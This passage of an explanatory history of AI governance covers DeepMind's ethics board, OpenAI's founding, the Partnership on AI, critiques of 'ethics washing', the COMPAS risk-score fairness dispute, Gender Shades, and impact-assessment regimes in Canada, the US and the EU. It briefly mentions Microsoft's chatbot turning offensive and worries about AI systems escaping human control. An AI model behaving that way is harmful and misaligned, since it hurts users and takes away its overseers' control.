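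If that account is right, the agreement would have given the board far more power than most corporate ethics boards, whose advice executives are free to ignore. It would have held the most valuable thing the company could ever make. But outsiders learned of the board from a leak and had no way to judge whether it would work. Some 20 months after the sale, Hassabis told the BBC that Google was still setting it up. In January 2016 he said it had convened and was "progressing very well", and that its main purpose at that point was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not say who sat on it or what it discussed.

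Nick Bostrom defended the silence, telling The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term questions, so doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly. That is a fair reason for a slow start, but a weaker one for keeping the members' names secret. DeepMind had shown that it could be more open when it set up a separate panel for its work with British hospitals. That panel's members were unpaid, included the editor of the *Lancet*, and could criticise the company in public. The panel dealt with DeepMind's work with patients, about which the public already had strong views. Google disbanded the panel when it moved the health team into a new Google division in late 2018.

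Google's attempt at a public board went worse. In 2019 it announced an eight-member external council that would meet four times that year to consider matters such as military AI and authoritarian states' use of AI. Piper (2019) reports in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council lasted barely more than a week. Much of the anger was about one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. A secret board avoids such objections only because the public does not know who its members are.

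Tallinn had given an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example of what such boards were for. As of 2026, they seem to have had little influence on that subject. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who resigned over a Pentagon deal writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign one, and that Google then signed it without restrictions against "killer robots" or mass surveillance. This is one person's account, but Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) also describes an employee revolt over defence work. In August 2026 Hassabis told staff that he was handing over day-to-day operations, in a reorganisation that employees said would pull DeepMind closer to Google. A contract to keep Google at a distance can't have meant much by then, unless its terms apply only once someone declares that general AI exists.

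### The founding of OpenAI

While Hassabis was asking for debate, two people who distrusted his company were planning to compete with it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and which would "aggressively support all regulation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message. The emails in it became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts, so they are a selection that suited one side or the other.

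A month later Altman set out his plan in more detail. Five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when this was not obvious. He also thought it best to hold back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was running, then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. He expected more people to support it at that stage. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

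This exchange is some of the best evidence about what the founders put first. They took the danger seriously in private, which counts against the idea that their talk of safety was only for show. But they chose to build the laboratory first and put off the letter. Altman may have been right that a letter from the head of a serious project would carry more weight. However, the same reasoning can postpone a letter indefinitely, because its author can always expect to be more important later.

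OpenAI, which was supposed to make AI safer, launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Musk had insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to the spending of Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. On the morning of the launch, before the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to the new staff and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000.

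The founders' reasoning has a weakness. If AI is dangerous, another well-funded laboratory may bring the danger closer, and publishing its research may give the technology to someone careless. One of Musk's correspondents, whose name is redacted in the released copy, saw this at once and wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied to Musk and his colleagues that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. But he wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

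OpenAI's public argument relied on a balance of power. Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed telling *Wired* that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any single bad actor in check. This depends on defence being about as easy as attack. Spreading good antivirus software helps protect everyone, but a thousand people who can each make a dangerous pathogen do not protect one another. The argument also fails if one system gets far ahead of the rest. This is Bostrom's fourth step, and apparently what Musk feared. In February 2016 Musk thought the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. The researchers Grace surveyed that year gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years.

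By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were worried about one another. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in early 2018, and a year later OpenAI created a company that could take investment.

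Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had strayed from its mission and become beholden to Microsoft. OpenAI responded by publishing his own messages to show that he had backed a for-profit plan and demanded billions of dollars to keep up with Google (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and rejected his claims. The jury found that he had missed the three-year time limit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Its role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to DW. Musk said he would appeal.

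The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the questions about timing, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. In 2015, Altman had given competition with Google as a reason to found OpenAI as a non-profit.

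### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, five competitors, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Horvitz and Suleyman became its interim chairs, and Facebook sent Yann LeCun to the board. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) promised "a forum for open discussion" and new models of accountability.

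The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists four goals: to develop and share best practices, to advance public understanding, to provide an open platform for discussion, and to encourage socially useful applications. None of these goals commits members to do anything. Companies fund much of the work through membership dues, and foundations fund the rest. At the launch, the five founding companies held five of the ten board seats and said that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the Partnership was meant at least partly to defuse public concern. He considered the fear of losing jobs rational, and the fear of a singularity irrational or at least premature.

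The Partnership grew quickly. Apple joined within months, and by October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members. Over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). But the Partnership lost its only Chinese company when Baidu left, as *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* records, and then had no member from China, one of the two leading producers of AI.

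In its first four years the Partnership argued for special visas for AI researchers, oversaw a contest to detect faked videos, and opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. It later started a public database of AI incidents, which is probably its most useful contribution to risk assessment because it records failures that the companies involved would rather forget. It also published a code of practice for companies that make synthetic images and sound.

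The Partnership, several of whose members sold face recognition systems, published an explanation of how the systems work but took no position on whether anyone should use them. In *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems*, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the clearer definitions but repeated its demand for "red lines". Access Now left the Partnership soon afterwards.

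### Musk against Zuckerberg

Musk did publicly ask for regulation. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should act before anything went wrong. He argued that governments usually regulate after an accident, which would be too late with AI.

About a week later, someone asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about such warnings during a live broadcast from his garden. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who drum up doomsday scenarios and called them "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited". Newspapers covered the quarrel eagerly, though neither man had given the other a reason to change his mind.

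Zuckerberg had explained his view better the year before. An email from a *New York Times* journalist to Musk's office quotes Zuckerberg calling Musk's fears "hysterical" and saying that a disaster from AI seemed much less likely than one from widespread disease or violence. He thought machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up", and cited a program that he said could diagnose skin cancer from a phone picture. The comparison with disease is a real claim about risk, and most AI researchers in 2016 would probably have agreed with it. But it addresses only how likely a disaster is, and societies also spend heavily to prevent unlikely ones. His exception for messing something up also covers most of what worried Musk.

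Musk replied to his staff that powerful technologies always bring both benefits and dangers, and that the best safeguard was to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. He pointed to Microsoft's chatbot, which had turned offensive soon after its release that spring. The accident was small but real, and neither man used such a concrete example in 2017.

Musk and Zuckerberg could have argued about whether early rules would do more good than harm. Delaying tools like Zuckerberg's skin cancer program would hurt patients. Musk's case depends on whether anybody could still pass a law after the first serious accident. Regulators can learn from early failures in the usual way if those failures are small, like the chatbot's, but not if the first one is a fast loss of control.

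### The charge of ethics washing

By 2019 critics were calling the companies' preference for discussion "ethics washing". The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused firms of building an industry of it. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he warned that they paid for academic research to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation.

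The fullest evidence came in December 2019 from Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept, Ochigame describes three possible policies for a technology: no legal regulation, mild regulation that requires technical adjustments, and strict regulation that limits or bans its use. Ochigame argues that companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third, and that talk of "fairness" and "responsible practices" suits them because it implies that adjustments are enough. The article lists the scandals of 2018, from Facebook's loss of private data to Google's work for the Pentagon, alongside the ethical principles and bias-testing tools that the same firms published that year.

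Ochigame's private evidence is stronger than the timing of the companies' principles, because a company that sincerely regretted a scandal would also publish principles afterwards. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement to a California council about a bill on bail, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated scoring defendants as a technical problem that better data could solve. Their director, Joichi Ito, complained to a financier that the Partnership weakened what the group tried to say. In January 2019 Ochigame joined a meeting at which Ito and Suleyman discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", although both said that they had begun with nobler intentions. If the account is accurate, Suleyman, one of the Partnership's founding chairs, shared much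 of the critics' view within three years of launching it. He did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Ochigame was a campaigner as well as a witness, and volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons. Bail is also an awkward example because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major firms in the Partnership sold such tools, so they had little money at stake. The final statement added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing, and VentureBeat describes the Partnership as having opposed the tools. Ochigame calls the addition a "meek concession", but it suggests that members who objected could change the text, at least where no member's sales depended on it.

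Face recognition is a better test, because Amazon and Microsoft sold it. Access Now wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance and did not expect the Partnership to support one. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote that it had hoped to influence companies but did not find that the Partnership had changed their attitude or made them consult civil society systematically. It also saw an "increasingly smaller role" for groups like itself.

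Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, replied through VentureBeat that agreement among such different members takes time, and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would have the most effect. She also said its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies. It was reasonable to ask for time. Her claim about influence may also be true, but nobody outside can check it, and DeepMind had asked for the same trust in its ethics board.

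In June 2020, during enormous protests against police racism, weeks of public pressure led Amazon and Microsoft to suspend sales of face recognition to American police. Four years of discussion among the members had not achieved this.

Critics who say that debate *delayed* regulation would also need to show that laws came later, or were weaker, than they otherwise would have been. Their evidence for this is weaker. San Francisco and three other cities banned face recognition in 2019, when the companies' enthusiasm for ethics was at its height. Microsoft did try to shape a law in Washington State, but it used ordinary lobbying for a bill that required tests for bias. The ethics debate probably helped that lobbying by making such tests sound like a complete answer, but this is a smaller effect than Metzinger claimed. The charge is weaker still for general AI, because in 2015 hardly any critics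 could have said what a law should contain either.

Access Now's deeper objection concerned risk assessment itself. It preferred human rights assessments and outright prohibitions to "an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". A company that assesses the risk of a face recognition system usually assumes that some version of the system will be acceptable, but Access Now thought that some uses were wrong however well the system worked. The HSE's category of unacceptable risks could in principle include such uses, but nobody at the Partnership had the authority to place a member's product in that category.

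### The same people on regulation in 2025 and 2026

Hassabis's decade ended in September 2025. By then he, Altman, Suleyman and Horvitz had all signed a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Suleyman had earlier called such fears overblown. The four signatories and their old opponents are less united in what they now say about rules.

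| Person | 2015 to 2017 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | "Much too early" for regulation | Asked in February 2026 for smart regulation of serious risks, including loss of control |
| Altman | Would "aggressively support all regulation" | Told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, but said in February 2026 that the world urgently needed safeguards |
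| Horvitz | Wrote about research and public dialogue, not law | Argued in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| Musk | Regulate before anything goes wrong | His company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI |
| Zuckerberg | Doomsday warnings are "irresponsible" | His company refused to sign the code at all, though he wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns |

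Altman has changed his position the most, moving both toward and away from regulation. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful systems, which is a form of approval before release. Two years later he told senators that this kind of rule would make America lose the race with China. In Delhi in February 2026 he called for safeguards in general and perhaps an international body like the one for atomic energy. A company can consistently want a world agency and oppose a national one, because a rule that binds every competitor puts it at less of a disadvantage than a rule that binds it alone. But an international agency is much less likely to exist soon. Brockman has helped to fund a political campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws.

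Horvitz's position shows why a scientist's views are not a reliable guide to their company's policy. He said that regulation could help the field advance, while newspapers reported that Microsoft and other large firms were lobbying for the ban he criticised. In December 2025 Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's consumer AI, said the company would stop developing any system that threatened to escape human control. This promise is stronger than any DeepMind's founders made in 2015, but like the old ethics board, it leaves the company to decide when to stop.

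## The dispute over a criminal risk score and the first impact assessments

The bill that divided members of the Partnership on AI in 2018 concerned computer programs that assign risk scores to defendants. In 2016, journalists had compared one such program's scores with what the defendants did next. Their findings started an argument about what makes a score fair, and helped turn a general worry about biased decisions into a procedure, the impact assessment, that some governments now require.

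### What ProPublica found in Florida

Many American judges see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime when they decide whether to release that person before trial. Northpointe developed COMPAS, one of the most widely used tools for making these estimates. COMPAS calculates a score from 1 to 10 using the answers to 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials look up in criminal records. Race is not one of the inputs. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

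In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an article by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared two people arrested in Florida over thefts worth about $80 each. One, a Black 18-year-old woman, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. The other, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted tools and had a conviction for armed robbery. Her risk score was high and his was low. Two years later she had faced no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

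Two cases prove little, because any imperfect score will rank some pairs of people in the wrong order. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a larger test. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They used names and dates of birth to match these people to court records up to April 2016, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. When they checked 400 random cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and compared these predictions with the outcomes for 7,214 people.

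| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

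Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The gap in false alarms remained when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of crime, with rates of 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones.

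The scores were not very accurate for anyone. COMPAS rates the risk of violent crime separately, and only one in five people with a medium or high score on that scale were charged with a violent crime within two years.

ProPublica published its data, and many researchers used them for three years before anyone reported a serious flaw. The economist Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept reoffenders with less than two years of follow-up but dropped people with equally short follow-up who had not reoffended. The data therefore contained 998 reoffenders too many, and the overall reoffending rate was 45.1 per cent instead of 36.2. ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false alarm rates don't change at all, because they count only people who did not reoffend, and the share of reoffenders with low scores hardly changes.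 But the scores look less useful, because only about 52 per cent of people with a medium or high score reoffended at the corrected rate, not 61 per cent.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe based its defence on the figures in the last row of the table. Of the people with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white ones reoffended, so a judge could draw roughly the same conclusion about either. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, checked whether a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, and found that it did. Statisticians call this calibration. For every score *s*,

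P(reoffends | score *s*, Black) = P(reoffends | score *s*, white).

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed on ProPublica's own data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated, which is a serious defence of the score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of reoffending for one group and 40 per cent for the other, judges would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to race.

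### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe had measured different things, and four quantities show how they are connected. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high enough score to be flagged anyway. Chouldechova showed that

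FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting. In a group of 3,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 1,500 reoffend. A score with an FNR of 0.35 misses 35 per cent of them and flags the other 975. If the score's PPV is 0.6, those 975 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, and the remaining 650 are false alarms. That is 43 per cent of the 1,500 people who do not reoffend.

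Suppose a second group of 3,000 people has a base rate of 0.4 and the same PPV and FNR. The score flags 780 of the 1,200 reoffenders and 520 of the 1,800 people who do not reoffend, or 29 per cent. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who will not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

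In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, any imperfect score that was equally precise for both groups would have had unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica by removing a biased question unless it also gave up equal precision.

Under the formula, though, the gap did not have to be as large as ProPublica found. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants, while the difference in base rates alone would have made it about 1.6 times as high. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap, and was slightly more precise for Black defendants, which narrowed it.

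Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result without assuming a cut-off between low and high scores. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any way of estimating risk, so a judge who relies on experience alone faces the same conflict.

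### What the arithmetic leaves open

People still have to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. A judge has reason to want calibration because she needs to know what a score means, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about false alarms. Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, likelihoods and losses can't settle this, because it has no column for who suffers the loss. Two scores with the same number of mistakes would look equally risky in it, even if one made most of its mistakes about a single group.

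A court could equalise the false positive rates by using different cut-offs, such as detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, showed that the best way to equalise these rates uses a separate cut-off for each race. They estimated from the Broward data that such constraints can substantially reduce public safety, because the court releases some higher-risk people and detains some lower-risk ones instead. Separate cut-offs would also hold people to different standards because of their race. The researchers' estimate includes only immediate harms and benefits, not any longer-term effect of detaining more people from one community.

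All these results also depend on arrest records. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime, but police catch 90 per cent of the offenders in one and 70 per cent in the other. The records will show base rates of 45 and 35 per cent, and a score that matches them will make the more heavily policed neighbourhood look more dangerous, although people in both reoffend equally often. A calibration test can't reveal the mistake because it uses the same records. If policing in Broward County differed in this way, Northpointe's defence is weaker than it looks, because part of the difference in base rates came from policing rather than behaviour, though we can't tell from the data how much.

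Even if a risk score is biased, courts might not be fairer without it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a study in Virginia, where agencies chosen at random began to use guidelines based on a risk score. Their defendants were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial, and those released were on average less risky than defendants released elsewhere. Unequal errors might be easier to accept if far fewer people went to jail, but deciding that requires comparing the score with what judges would do without it.

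### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, the computer scientists Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found a different kind of disparity in software that analyses faces. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Developers had been testing such software on unrepresentative collections of faces. In two well-known ones, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin.

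Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they have many women in parliament and, between them, populations at both ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers ran the test in April and May 2017 and calculated error rates for four groups.

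| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women, but a customer who saw only the last column might think it suitable for everyone. Photographs from some of the African parliaments were lower in quality, which might have explained the difference in error rates, so Buolamwini and Gebru also checked South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there about men or lighter-skinned women, but its error rate for darker-skinned women was 23.8 per cent.

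The test measured how well the systems guessed a person's sex, not whether they could identify a suspect, and it used portraits that were easier to classify than pictures from a street camera. Buolamwini and Gebru thought errors would be more common in harder conditions.

The disparity was also easier to remove than the one in COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that perfect prediction would remove the conflict between kinds of fairness. Nobody can come close to predicting crime perfectly, but software can tell men from women in a clear portrait almost perfectly, and it already did for lighter-skinned men. The companies could therefore help one group without harming another.

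*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. It found that the three companies named in the first study had updated their products within seven months of that study's release, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4 per cent and Kairos's was 22.5 per cent.

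This is good but not conclusive evidence that public embarrassment works, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Greater accuracy also doesn't address the concerns of people who object to face analysis itself. It may even make it easier for police to watch a crowd, the use Access Now wanted to ban.

### AI Now's proposal

Outsiders found the problems with COMPAS and the face software only after they were in use. The obvious next step was to require a check beforehand. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that AI ethics gained momentum when systems in use began to cause visible, documented harm. Research on AI safety, by contrast, had roots in arguments about existential risk, like Bostrom's, which concerned machines that did not yet exist.

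In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a procedure for public agencies. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, cite ProPublica's article in their first footnote. Under their proposal, an agency that wanted to buy or build an automated decision system would have to do the following:

1. Publish its definition of an automated decision system, so that people could see what it had left out. A spell-checker should not count, but a tool that evaluates teachers should.
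2. Disclose each system, with its purpose, its reach and a timetable for introducing it.
3. Assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and plan how to deal with them.
4. Explain how outside researchers would get access to the system once it was running.
5. Invite comments from the public, and answer them before making a final decision.

People could then challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court, and the agency would have to renew it regularly, perhaps every two years.

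Reisman and colleagues borrowed much of this from older procedures. Since 1970 American federal agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before major projects such as dams or motorways. Other agencies write privacy assessments, and some companies write human rights assessments. European law requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data, but they don't have to publish the result or let outside researchers review it. AI Now wanted to require publication and give outside researchers a right of review.

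The proposal would have helped the people who investigated COMPAS. ProPublica had been able to get only the basics of the formula from Northpointe, which kept the calculations secret as proprietary information. AI Now wanted agencies to make vendors give up secrecy over tests of accuracy and bias, and to treat a refusal as a warning sign. But an assessment made before a purchase could not have produced ProPublica's table, because it takes two years to find out who reoffends. The county would have needed results from elsewhere, or an outside study later. And although officials would have had to discuss fairness, the procedure gives no rule for choosing between equal precision and equal error rates.

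### Canada's questionnaire

Canada was the first country to make such a procedure compulsory across its federal government. In 2019 the Treasury Board, which sets rules for other departments, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the directive, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use. The rules cover systems that departments built or bought after April 2020, whether the software decides alone or only advises an official. Canadian officials had been developing their assessment in 2018, so they did not simply copy AI Now's.

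The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, up from 51 in an earlier version. They cover the data, the algorithm, how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. The answers are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage a project scores determines its impact level. Another 41 questions cover precautions, such as consulting the people affected and letting them appeal.

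The level then determines what a department has to do. These were the main requirements before the Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025:

| Impact level | Share of points | Typical effects | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | None | Software may decide | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may decide | No special approval |
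| III, high | 51–75% | Lasting, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Permanent | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

This is the military's risk grid adapted to government decisions, but the American safety standard has separate scales for severity and likelihood, while the Canadian questionnaire adds everything into a single score. Points for sensitive data can therefore make up for a lack of points for permanent harm. An official who sees only the total can't tell which it reflects, though the published answers do show this.

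The scoring also has some odd effects. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions, its risk score falls by 15 per cent. A project with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, would be at Level III, but good precautions would reduce its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and move it to Level II. Under the requirements in the table, a person would then no longer have to make the final decision. Precautions do reduce risk, but it is strange for a good appeals process to make it easier to take people out of the decision. Officials who don't know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score. This rule denies them credit for precautions they may not have taken, but it also makes a system that nobody understands look safer.

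*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* calls the Canadian version "checklist-style", and Reisman and colleagues had warned that agencies could tick off an assessment and forget it. Canada adopted AI Now's ideas of disclosure and expert review, but not a compulsory period for public comment or a special right to challenge an assessment. People can appeal against a decision about themselves, but this is harder if they don't realise that a system treats a whole group badly.

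The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists challenges including periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. In 2026 the Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* still included an instruction for departments to consult the directive before adopting AI.

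### NIST's framework and the EU AI Act

The United States took a looser approach. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework at Congress's request. The framework has four functions, which an organisation should carry out: *govern* (decide who is responsible), *map* (identify the system's purpose and the people it could affect), *measure* (measure the risks) and *manage* (decide which risks to deal with first).

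The framework is voluntary, and NIST deliberately lets companies that follow it decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas Britain's HSE sets limits for the firms it regulates. NIST lists fairness among the qualities of trustworthy AI and acknowledges that these qualities can conflict. A company could therefore follow the framework and still sell a score with the same error rates as COMPAS. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. American federal agencies have a stricter duty under a White House memo of April 2025, which requires them to write an impact assessment for any "high-impact" use of AI. The memo does not apply to local agencies such as a county sheriff's office in Florida.

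The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies as well as governments. Lawmakers sorted uses of AI into four categories and wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality | Nobody may sell or use the system |
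| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking | Risk management, checks for biased data, record-keeping and human oversight |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, faked videos | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No special duties |

A score like COMPAS, which draws on criminal records as well as personal characteristics, would probably count as high-risk. Public bodies must also assess how most high-risk systems they use would affect fundamental rights. They have to describe the possible harms, who could suffer them, how people will supervise the system and what will happen if things go wrong. They then send the results to a regulator. This is close to AI Now's idea, except that the EU's database lists police systems in a section the public can't see.

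The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but lawmakers sorted systems into categories in advance by listing uses, so nobody calculates either to classify a system. A list is easier to enforce than an estimate, and it lets lawmakers ban a use however well the system works, as Access Now had demanded. But a harmless hiring tool may face more rules than a dangerous system that nobody thought to list. The lawmakers allowed some exceptions, and the European Commission can propose changes to the list.

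The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as policing and hiring would apply by December 2027 at the latest. More than ten years could therefore pass between ProPublica's article and the first full European assessment of a score like COMPAS.

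### Do assessments change decisions?

Environmental impact statements have the longest record. Reisman and colleagues say the statements have by no means solved environmental damage but have made federal agencies more sensitive to it and the public better informed. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the law forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so agencies do not have to choose the least harmful option.

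In 2008, the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two American departments that were planning to put radio chips in travel documents and had the same legal duty to assess privacy. They found that the Department of Homeland Security, which had an independent privacy officer with expert staff, took the duty much more seriously than the State Department did. The comparison covers only two cases, but it suggests that requiring an assessment achieves little unless someone in the department has the knowledge and standing to object.

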